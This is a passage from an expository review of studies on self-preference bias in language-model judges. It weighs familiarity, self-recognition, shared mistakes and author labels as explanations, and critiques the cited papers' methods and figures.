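Familiarity and self-recognition usually go together, so telling them apart requires unusual texts, such as one that reads like the judge's own but was written by someone else. The judge should overrate such a text even when it identifies the text as someone else's if familiarity drives the preference, but only when it mistakes the text for its own if recognition does. The Llama result fits the familiarity explanation, but the researchers did not ask the Llama models who had written the answers, so the models may have mistaken the answers for their own.

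The other useful case is text that the judge wrote, reworded until it is no longer predictable to the judge. The advantage should disappear if judges favour familiar text, but remain if they favour their own text and can still recognise it. Paraphrasing alone can't distinguish these explanations, because it is likely to make the text both less familiar and harder to recognise. A better test would vary how predictable the text is while still telling the judge who wrote it, for instance by naming the author in the prompt.

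Results on altered text so far don't settle whether judges favour familiar text or their own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that the style of the answers and the data used in the judge's later training affect self-preference, and that changing them can reduce it. Style makes a text familiar, but it is also a clue to who wrote it.

Researchers who disguise authorship to reduce self-preference may also have less of it to remove than they assume. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the set-up of a study that had used synonyms and paraphrasing to disguise authorship, in which models judged answers to reading-comprehension questions. Two of the three judges favoured their own wrong answers no more than another model's wrong answers.

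### Preference for a model's own family

Another way to separate the accounts is to give a judge text from other models in its family, but none of its own. Models in a family share training data and methods, so text from one should be familiar to the others. If the judge still favours its family's text, the reason can't be that it recognises its own work, unless it mistakes the other models' text for its own.

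Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four families of open models (Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. The researchers write that no judge scored its own output. However, they list only two sizes of model per family and had both judge the same answers, so some judges may have scored their own work in an additional run.

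A judge's apparent preference for its own family is its average support for that family's answers minus its average support for the other families' answers. In this panel, the apparent preferences mostly reflected answer quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers, the best in the panel, an average of 0.620 and the other three families' answers 0.460, for an apparent preference of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers, the worst in the panel, 0.497 and the others 0.501, for an apparent preference of almost zero. Across the four families, the correlation between apparent preference and answer quality was 0.95.

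Awuni and colleagues therefore held the writer constant and compared the judges. They asked whether a model family's answers did better with a judge from the same family than with the other three judges.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
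| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

The average difference is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Yi's preference is as large as Qwen's, although the obvious comparison does not show it. The effect may be larger in judgments that do not depend on order. The judges named different winners in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and the researchers counted each of these as a tie. In the remaining pairs the average difference was 0.211, though these pairs are not a random sample and come disproportionately from the more consistent judges.

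The same study also measured familiarity by recording the probability that each judge gave to the tokens in the first 400 characters of every answer. The mean log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, which correspond to perplexities of about 2.0 and 4.0.

They then used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the contribution of several factors at once. With controls for the quality, style and length of the answers, an answer from the judge's own model family had 35% higher odds of getting the judge's support (a coefficient of 0.299). When they added the difference in log-probability between the two answers, the coefficient fell by 61% to 0.116, or 12% higher odds, but remained statistically significant.

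This does not show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Awuni and colleagues warn that adding a variable to this type of regression can shift the coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. Another factor, such as shared standards for what a good answer contains, might also make a family's text both more predictable and more highly rated. But the opening 400 characters are only a rough measure of how familiar a whole answer is, so the remaining 39% may include some unmeasured familiarity.

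An earlier study by researchers at Amazon found family preference in some developers' models only. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answer 596 prompts and then score all 5,364 answers on qualities such as helpfulness and faithfulness. Three trained people scored each answer as well. The regression has roughly this form:

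judge's score = judge's leniency + slope × human score + bonus for own text + bonus for own family

A hypothetical judge has a slope of 0.8, no leniency and a bonus of 0.25 for its own text. For an answer that people rated 0.5, this judge would give 0.40 if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge itself did. The family bonus applies only to text by other models in the judge's family, so it does not include self-preference.

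The GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own text, while two older Claude models barely did and Llama 3 8B marked its own text down. Controlling for length made almost no difference to these estimates.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found a small self-preference, which they compare with a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so a shift of this size can change which model ranks first.

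Imprecise human scores may account for part of the bonus that strong models gave themselves. If the raters missed some of the ways GPT-4o's answers were better, the regression would count GPT-4o's recognition of them as bias. Imprecise scores can't easily explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the scores of Claude v2, a much weaker model. It is also unclear why familiarity would produce family preference in Claude and GPT but not in Llama, whose 8B and 70B versions also have much in common. Awuni and colleagues found a preference in a later Llama generation, but it was the smallest of the four they measured.

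Family preference also appears in judges that score image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions, producing 1,296,000 scores. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how well each model's captions scored on average, they found that all 12 judges were more favourable than average to their own captions. Some related models also favoured one another. LLaVA-1.5, for example, favoured captions by other LLaVA models. The researchers suspect that shared training data and reused components are responsible, which would fit the familiarity account. Their adjusted scores show which models each judge favours, but not by how many points.

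### Self-preference on fixed criteria

If style fully explained self-preference, judges should be fairer when answering narrow factual questions about a text. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 recent judges on rubrics, where the judge decides whether an output meets each criterion in a list. A program can check the answers on two of their three benchmarks. One has 541 prompts with instructions such as using no commas, and the other has programming problems with 5,685 tests.

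They looked only at criteria that an output had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They then divided this error rate for the judge's own outputs by the error rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge overlooks its own failures twice as often as unrelated models' failures.

On the instruction prompts, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were close to 1, and the excess was statistically reliable for only two judges. On the programming tests, the ratio was 20.15 for GPT-5, 5.97 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on these tests, so its high ratio is based on a small number of errors.

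A model that programs well fails mostly on hard problems, where its mistakes are also hard to spot. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often the 12 judges assessed them correctly and recalculated the ratios for each group. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups. GPT-OSS's ratio fell to 1.13 in the hardest group, which is not reliably different from 1, so much of its apparent self-preference may come from the difficulty of the problems it failed.

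The third benchmark, HealthBench, uses doctors' criteria to grade medical conversations, and many of the criteria are matters of opinion. No program could check the verdicts, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points more out of 100 than its general leniency would predict. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points more and also raised the scores of two larger models in its family by 8.5 and 5.8 points.

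Pombal and colleagues describe this as a preference within the Gemma family, but their figures support that only when the smallest Gemma is the judge. The two larger Gemmas overrated the smallest by 3.1 and 4.4 points, but both Llama judges and two of the Qwen judges overrated it by similar amounts, between 3.2 and 4.9 points. The larger Gemmas also slightly underrated themselves and each other. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS underrated each other too, although GPT-5 clearly favoured itself. Because GPT-5's preference didn't extend to GPT-OSS, recognition explains it more easily than familiarity does, unless the two models write very differently.

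The study also compared the two explanations directly and found that self-preference was less closely related to perplexity than to the length of the output and the judge's ability to recognise its own output. This conflicts with the conclusion of Wataoka and colleagues. The tasks differ, and style is less relevant to looking for commas than to choosing the better of two chat answers. The judges are also two years newer.

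Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared outputs in pairs than when they checked criteria or gave a single score. They suggest that judges recognise their own text more easily when it is next to another text, and the tests of self-recognition in pairs support this. But a pair also makes it easier to notice which text is more familiar, so the result could come from either self-recognition or familiarity.

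### Shared mistakes

GPT-5's leniency towards its own faulty programs could also arise because it misunderstands a problem in the same way when writing a program and when judging it. It would then overlook the error whoever wrote the program, without recognising the author or responding to a familiar style.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, provide evidence on this point by measuring how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance:

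similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For each multiple-choice question, the observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option according to its own probabilities. Goel and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products. Suppose two models each put an average of 0.6 on the right option and every question has four options. Independent models would agree on the right option with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and on one of the three wrong options with probability 0.4 × 0.4 / 3, or about 0.05, for a total of 0.41. If the two models' observed agreement is 0.55, their similarity is (0.55 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.23. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. This measure counts different wrong answers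 as disagreement, which earlier measures of shared errors did not.

The researchers put 8,707 difficult questions from 14 subjects to 39 models in two forms. They used the multiple-choice form to measure accuracy and similarity. In the open form, the models wrote their answers, and nine judges marked each one right or wrong without seeing the correct solution.

Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84, partly because good judges resemble good models. After controlling for the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, all statistically significant. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the smaller Qwen had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%.

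Goel and colleagues compare this to the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge without the correct solution will accept a wrong answer if it would make the same mistake itself, so models that make the same mistakes will give one another higher scores even if style has no effect. Rewriting answers in a neutral style would remove a preference for familiar style, but it wouldn't correct shared mistakes. GPT-4 marks mathematics better when it has a reference answer, which suggests that giving the judge a correct solution would help with those.

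Perplexity does not separate familiar wording from shared beliefs, because a wrong answer also has low perplexity for a judge that would have given the same answer. When Awuni and colleagues added token probabilities to their regression, they may have been adjusting for shared beliefs as well as familiar wording. A judge from another developer helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the model it is judging, and Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

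### What familiarity leaves unexplained

Familiarity explains well how the open judges of 2023 behaved. It also explains much of the preference judges show for models in their own family, which recognition of their own text does little to explain. It explains the results from training less well. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own, and it then ranked Qwen's answers higher. Familiarity could explain this only if the training had also made Qwen's text more predictable to GPT-OSS.

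Familiarity also cannot explain why a judge changes its score for the same text when the prompt names a different author, because the text is just as predictable as before.

Awuni and colleagues suggest varying how predictable a text is while holding its quality fixed. That requires an independent standard of quality. Without one, even the size of the self-preference is uncertain.

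## Tests that separate bias from deserved preference

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics problems and other tasks with checkable answers to measure how often a judge is right when it favours its own answer.

### Tasks with checkable answers

The judges were 11 open models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from the small Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Using the same opponents matters because a judge that faces only weak ones will rightly choose its own answers more often. The tasks were the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and programming problems that come with tests.

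A judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and each time it could pick one or call a tie. If it picked an answer once and called a tie once, the researchers counted the pick. If it picked a different answer each time, they counted a tie.

Models that solved more problems also favoured themselves more often, with correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.82 for knowledge and 0.77 for code. But on pairs with exactly one correct answer, these models also tended to pick the correct answer more often, whoever had written it. When Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B favoured their own answers on such pairs, each was right 97% of the time in mathematics and between 81% and 89% of the time in knowledge and code. Chen and colleagues therefore advise developers to check how well a model does a task before using it to judge that task.

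When its own answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, however, Qwen 2.5 72B still picked its own 86% of the time in mathematics, 74% in knowledge and 63% in code. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the figures were 58%, 54% and 47%. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but they were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong and the other was right. This pattern was clear in mathematics and knowledge but weaker in code.

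The 86% is less reliable than it looks. It is the average of seven percentages, one per opponent, and five of them are 100%. Some of those percentages must come from a handful of problems, because a model with one billion parameters seldom solves a problem that a model with 72 billion fails. Against GPT-4o, the strongest opponent, the figure was 53%.

The researchers also contrast the 86% with the 55% of all mathematics comparisons in which the same model favoured itself. The two rates don't seem to come from the same verdicts. Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, favoured itself over GPT-4o on only six of the 500 problems, yet reportedly did so on 36.3% of those that GPT-4o alone had solved. Six or fewer choices can't make up 36.3% of any whole number of problems. The 36.3% figure may leave out ties. It is safer to compare the judges' rates on their own failures with one another than with their overall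 rates.

### A panel in place of an answer key

No program can mark a travel post or a translation. For such tasks, *Beyond the Surface* uses a panel of three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). None of the three was itself a main judge, though one of the judges, Gemma 2 9B, comes from Google, as Gemini does. The measure is a subtraction:

bias = judge's win rate for its own answers − panel's win rate for the same answers

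In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B. The panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so by this standard Qwen slightly underrated them. Comparing Qwen's judgment only with that of the Llama model, which gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, could have suggested that Qwen overrated them.

The researchers compared the panel's verdicts with those of human annotators on 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. The panel gave the larger Llama 66% of the wins and the annotators gave it 63%, but the two agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs. The panel's mistakes partly cancelled out in the total, so its win rates are more trustworthy than its individual verdicts.

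The measured bias was far larger in small models. Against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B overrated its own answers by 41.7 percentage points and Qwen 2.5 14B by 2.1. The paper concludes that larger judges are less biased. This is in tension with the finding that strong models favor their own wrong answers more often than weaker ones do.

One problem is that the measure mixes a judge's bias with the gap in quality between the answers. The paper assumes that a judge's score for its own answer is the answer's quality plus a bias b, and that the chance of preferring it is σ(δ + b), where δ is the quality gap and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The measured bias is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ). When b = 0.5 and the two answers are equally good (δ = 0), the bias raises the judge's chance of preferring its own answer from 50% to 62.2%. If its own answer is much better (δ = 3), the same bias raises that chance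 from 95.3% to 97.1%, a shift almost seven times smaller. A strong model whose answers usually win can therefore have the same bias as a weak one but score much lower on this measure.

### Two errors that can cancel out

Roytburg and colleagues split the total bias into two parts. Accuracy here means the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer wins according to the reference verdict. Unearned self-preference is the average probability the judge gives its own answer when that answer should lose, and deserved self-preference is the average probability when it should win. Then

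bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned self-preference − accuracy × (1 − deserved self-preference)

The bias is the credit a judge gives its own answers when they should lose, minus the credit it denies them when they should win. Suppose a judge's answers deserve to win 70% of comparisons, and it favours itself in 40% of the comparisons it should lose and 90% of those it should win. It gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 in undeserved credit and denies 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 in deserved credit, so the bias is 0.05. Counting directly gives the same result, since the judge favours itself in 0.12 + 0.63 = 75% of comparisons, 5 percentage points more than it deserves.

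A judge can therefore have a bias near zero and still make large errors. If the judge in this example gave its winning answers 0.83 instead of 0.9, the two parts would cancel almost exactly, but the judge would still back 40% of its losing answers.

If a judge flips a coin, both rates in the formula are 0.5, and the bias becomes 0.5 − accuracy. A judge whose answers deserve to win 10% of the time then appears to overrate itself by 40 points, and one whose answers deserve to win 90% of the time appears to underrate itself by 40. This very likely explains the 41.7-point bias of Qwen 2.5 0.5B. When Roytburg and colleagues looked at its losing answers on the same collection of prompts, they found it had given them 49.8%. The bias reflects poor answers and an inability to judge, with no sign of favouritism.

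The same reasoning complicates another result from *Beyond the Surface*. Judges showed less bias after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote pairs of answers in a common attractive or humorous style. The bias of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points with the attractive style, and that of Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 8.4 to 5.9 with the humorous one. Rewriting may have reduced bias by removing the style each judge found familiar. But a strong model may also improve a weak answer when it rewrites it. If the weak model's answers then win more often, a judge that is close to guessing will seem less biased. The researchers checked that rewriting largely preserved the meaning of the answers, but the answers may still have read better.

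Chen and colleagues report the share of self-favouring verdicts that are correct, which differs from deserved self-preference. In the example above, 0.63 of the 0.75 self-favouring verdicts are correct, or 84%. If the same judge wrote better answers and deserved to win 90% of comparisons, the share would rise to 95% even though it judged exactly as before. The finding that strong models favour themselves mostly for good reason is therefore partly a result of their writing better answers. Chen and colleagues' separate measure of judging accuracy, which also rises with ability, is better evidence that strong models are good judges.

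### Swapping in another model's mistake

A judge may prefer its own wrong answer because the question is hard for it. Roytburg and colleagues compare such a judge to a student who can't solve an exam problem and so can't reliably spot the solution in a multiple-choice version. The judge would make the same error no matter who had written the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues had treated these cases as overconfidence, but they could not distinguish overconfidence from difficulty with their experiment.

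The control that Roytburg and colleagues devised keeps the question and the opponent's correct answer, and replaces the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. The judge then decides again. On tasks with no correct answer, both the judge's answer and its replacement must have lost to the same opponent's answer according to the reference verdict. The quantity of interest is the difference:

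excess = average of [probability given to own wrong answer − probability given to another model's wrong answer]

If several models got the question wrong, the researchers average over their answers. They then use a one-sided statistical test to check whether the excess is reliably above zero.

On the mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 72B showed a 99.6% preference for its own wrong solutions over correct ones by the much weaker Mistral 7B. It also showed a 94.7% preference for other models' wrong solutions over Mistral's correct ones. Only 4.9 points therefore had to do with the solutions being its own, so the 99.6% figure alone would greatly overstate its favouritism.

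The researchers applied the control to four earlier studies: the study by Chen and colleagues; *Beyond the Surface*; the 2024 study of news summaries; and the study that disguised authorship with paraphrases. Across 37,448 pairs, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The findings in 28 of the main table's 54 rows were still statistically significant. The following rows show the range. The fourth column is the difference between the third and fifth.

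| Judge | Test | Support for own wrong or worse answers | Support for others' wrong or worse answers | Excess | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | General instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
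| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

Measured self-preference thus falls from 54.1% to 20.0% for Qwen 2.5 72B on MATH500, from 65.4% to 23.3% for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, and from 47.2% to −22.8% for GPT-4 on the summaries.

The 89.6% figure matches the plain average of the percentage reductions in the 50 rows that don't concern news summaries. That average gives a test with 20 items as much weight as one with more than 2,000. It also includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur wherever a judge preferred other models' mistakes to its own, and these offset the rows where a clear bias remains. In the 28 rows that stayed significant, the average reduction was about 75%, so roughly a quarter of the original effect remained.

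The paper's prose does not always match its table either. According to the text, five of the 11 judges ended at or below zero on MATH500, but the table lists seven. Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference on general instructions falls from 49% to 3.2% after the control in the text, but from 39.1% to 6.8% in the table.

The control also reverses the conclusion about size in *Beyond the Surface*. On that paper's data, the excess for Qwen 2.5 models was about zero at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. On MMLU it rose at every step, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model. Small judges favor wrong answers regardless of which model wrote them, while large judges favor their own wrong answers more than other models'. A developer who picked a large judge to avoid self-preference would get better verdicts overall, but also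 more of the bias that depends on whose answer is being judged.

### How well the wrong answers match

The control only works if the replacement is as convincing a mistake as the original. A wrong answer may contain a slip in the last line, or it may make no sense. A strong judge probably makes the first kind of mistake more often than the models supplying the replacements do, which would give it good reason to prefer its own wrong answers.

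Roytburg and colleagues report several checks. Judges whose answers won often tended to get replacements from models that also won often, with a correlation of 0.85. Leaving out replacements from the judge's own family made little difference. This is reassuring, because a judge that also favours models from its own family would make the excess look too small. They then repeated the analysis with stricter matching on the mathematics, knowledge and code tasks.

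When the researchers used only the two models closest to the judge in ability, the average excess fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B, and from 11.6 to 3.9 for Qwen 2.5 32B. The 32B model's remaining excess has a standard error of 3.9, so it could easily be zero. The researchers describe the results as consistent with their main analysis, and the direction stays the same for most judges. But the drop for the two largest Qwen models suggests that some of their excess came from comparing good mistakes with poor ones.

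They also tried using only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. The excess stayed at about 12 points for Qwen 2.5 32B, fell to 7.9 for the 72B model and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. If judges favoured their own answers only because those answers contained their own misconceptions, the excess should have vanished. With the final answer fixed, only the explanation differs. The judge may prefer its own explanation because the wording or reasoning is familiar, or because it recognises the explanation as its own. The control removes the part of self-preference that comes from hard questions, but it doesn't separate familiarity from recognition.

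GPT-4's result on news summaries shows how a mismatch can work in the other direction. The replacement summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4, while the opposing summaries came from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 or people. If a newer model's summary lost to one by Llama 2, the loss may have been narrow or the reference verdict may have been wrong. GPT-4 would then have been right to give these summaries 70%. The excess of −22.8 is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 marks its own summaries down, but it does undermine the claim that GPT-4 favours its losing summaries because they are its own.

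GPT-5 produced those reference verdicts, using a prompt that the researchers had first tuned on a small set of human judgements. For the open-ended tasks from *Beyond the Surface*, they reused that paper's panel, whose members agreed moderately well (kappa values of 0.60 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Errors in the reference verdicts aren't a problem for mathematics and code. On the other tasks, they matter most for a judge that usually deserves to win, as with the human votes that Wataoka and colleagues used, though some of the effect cancels here because the same errors affect the replacements.

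These tests have a different weakness. Strong judges seldom fail, so there are few failures to study. The result for Qwen 2.5 72B on MATH500 comes from only 20 items, and its excess varied from 4.9 to 38.8 points depending on the opponent, though it is still unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004). The weaker results deserve more suspicion, because with 54 significance tests at the usual 5% threshold, two or three would pass by luck even if no judge favoured itself.

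The researchers also measured the judges' uncertainty with entropy, which is 1 when a judge gives two answers equal probability and 0 when it gives one answer all the probability. Entropy was similar whether the wrong answer was the judge's own or another model's, which they take as a sign that hard questions, rather than narcissism, explain the votes. This argument is weak because entropy doesn't show which answer the judge favours. If a judge gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 when the answer is its own and 0.4 when it is another model's, entropy is the same in both cases, but the judge picks the wrong answer only when it is its own.

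Panickssery and colleagues based the link between self-recognition and self-preference on models they had trained to recognise their own summaries. Roytburg and colleagues did not re-test those models, but used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as released to judge the summaries. The difficulty of judging the summaries also can't by itself explain why self-preference rose after training, because the texts stayed the same. The re-test therefore weakens the evidence that models without this training favoured themselves unfairly in 2024, while the fine-tuning result still faces the same objections as before.

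### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

In most of these experiments, the judge had to answer immediately with a single letter. When Chen and colleagues let five judges reason first, the judges backed their own mistakes less often. With about a hundred tokens of reasoning, the rate at which Qwen 2.5 7B backed its own mistakes in mathematics fell from 57% to 19%. For Qwen 2.5 32B on code, it fell from 50% to 30%. The drop was smaller on knowledge questions, from 73% to 69% for Llama 3.3 70B, perhaps because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

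They also tested models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, built on similar Qwen and Llama models. These had the lowest rates, down to 5% for the 32B version on code. But these are different models, and they judged their own answers, which also differed, so the drop isn't due to longer reasoning alone.

A judge that works through a problem may find the correct answer, and will then reject wrong answers no matter who wrote them. To see whether reasoning reduces favouritism as well as error, Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to judges that reasoned first. They call the results inconsistent. In their tables, excess self-preference on MMLU fell with reasoning for all five judges, although their text says self-preference rose. It fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B and from 17.1 to 10.3 for Qwen 2.5 32B. In mathematics the excess rose for three of the five judges,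 most for Qwen 2.5 14B, which went from −2.8 to 18.4.

Across the three tasks, the excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 cases. I would not rely on that count, because the two sets of results seem to cover different questions. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU comes from 58 items without reasoning and 591 with it.

 The comparison is between two different samples as much as between two ways of judging.

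There is little evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference bias on open-ended tasks. *Beyond the Surface* compares three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base. The ordinary chat version overrated its own answers by 2.6 points, one reasoning version by 4.8 and another by 0.6. When there is no solution to work out, a judge can use its reasoning to find arguments for the answer it already prefers.

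### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang and colleagues avoid right and wrong answers altogether and look for pairs in which neither answer is better. Twenty models answered 100 general prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers count as equally good if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25. A judge then reads its own answer beside an equally good one, in both orders, and the researchers count how often it picks its own both times. From this they subtract a baseline:

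bias = share of pairs in which the judge firmly picks its own answer − share of outside pairs in which it firmly picks a designated answer

The outside pairs contain two equally good answers by other models, one of which the researchers designate as the target.

By this measure, eight models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest self-preference. It firmly picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, at −0.229. It picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2%. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its ability to tell good answers from bad ones predicted how biased it was.

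The scores used to pair answers of equal quality are rough. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the gap that the method treats as negligible. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups agreed with the scores on 79.8% of pairs, although the researchers had chosen close cases. The researchers report that the main results held with a stricter or looser threshold for equal quality.

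A more serious weakness is that the baseline does not appear to remove general preferences for style or length, though Yang and colleagues say it does. By their definition, each outside pair can count twice, once with each answer as the target, and a judge with a firm choice picks the target in exactly one of the two cases. The baseline should therefore be about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, regardless of which features it favors. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer and happens to write the longest answers would pick its own every time. Its baseline would be 0.5, so the method would give it a self-preference of 0.5, even though it judged only by length, not authorship. The negative score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could likewise mean that its answers have some feature it disfavors in any model's answers.

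Unlike the control used by Roytburg and colleagues, this method covers ordinary close decisions, where bias is most likely to change the outcome, and it can detect judges that underrate their own outputs. The two methods can also give different results for the same model. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of −0.151 on equal pairs, but an excess of 23.3 points on its wrong MMLU answers and −3.8 on its wrong mathematics answers. Pombal and colleagues had likewise found Claude Sonnet 4.5 lenient towards its own faulty programs. A judge's self-preference evidently depends on the task and the measure, so a single score can't describe the model as a whole.

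Yang and colleagues also checked whether each model could judge answer quality, using 100 pairs in which one answer scored at least 2.5 points higher. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. The paper calls the six of these with a bias above 0.08 "Machiavellian Judges", which suggests strategy, though the experiment didn't measure it. Some capable reasoning models, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking (51%) and DeepSeek-R1 (55%), did surprisingly little better than guessing, so their bias scores mean little. The prompt demanded a single letter, which may have suited these models poorly.

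### A remedy based on separate criteria

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues have the judge pick a winner between the two answers on each of the five criteria separately, including relevance and accuracy. The answer that wins at least three criteria wins overall. The idea is that a familiar style can sway a general impression more easily than five specific decisions. Developers can apply this by changing the prompt, without retraining the judge, though the judge's longer responses cost more.

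The researchers report results for four models with a strong self-preference: LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models. The bias fell in all four, by 31.5% on average, and the models remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before the verdict worked less well and sometimes slightly increased the bias.

Most of the average improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three models must have improved by roughly 10 to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure, so they kept most of their self-preference. Because the baseline doesn't remove a preference for length or style, the new prompt may have made the judges fairer to other authors, or it may only have made them less swayed by some feature common in their own answers. Testing the prompt on Claude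 Sonnet 4.5 and the other models that marked themselves down would help settle this, since a prompt that corrects unfair judging should raise the scores they give their own answers.

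## Judges that are told whose work they are scoring

A judge may prefer its own answer to another because it is better, has a familiar style or contains a mistake the judge also makes. Researchers can rule out these explanations by showing the judge the same text twice and naming a different author each time, so that any consistent change in the score must come from the label. The 2024 experiment with swapped labels did not show whether GPT-4 favoured its own work or text attributed to a strong model.

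### Names carry a reputation

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of ten titles. The models then picked the best post for each title under four conditions: no labels, true labels, and two sets of false labels.

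Without labels, each judge picked its own posts 45 to 50% of the time, while a judge with no preference would pick them a third of the time. With true labels, Claude picked its own posts 60% of the time, up from 46.7%, while ChatGPT's rate fell from 50% to 44.7% and Gemini's fell from 45.3% to 11.3%. Gemini picked its own posts 51.4% of the time when they were labelled as Claude's.

The results of Saraf and colleagues fit a simple pattern that they describe themselves, in which the name "Claude" raised a post's chances with every judge and the name "Gemini" lowered them. Claude then looks biased towards itself under true labels, but ChatGPT also gave Claude's posts 11 points more once it could see the name. Bai and colleagues had likewise found that models associate good writing with a few well-known developers. Saraf and colleagues also write that judges consistently favoured the work they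 believed to be their own under the first set of false labels, but their examples don't support this. In one, Gemini favours posts labelled "Claude", and in the other, Claude favours posts labelled "ChatGPT", which Claude had in fact written.

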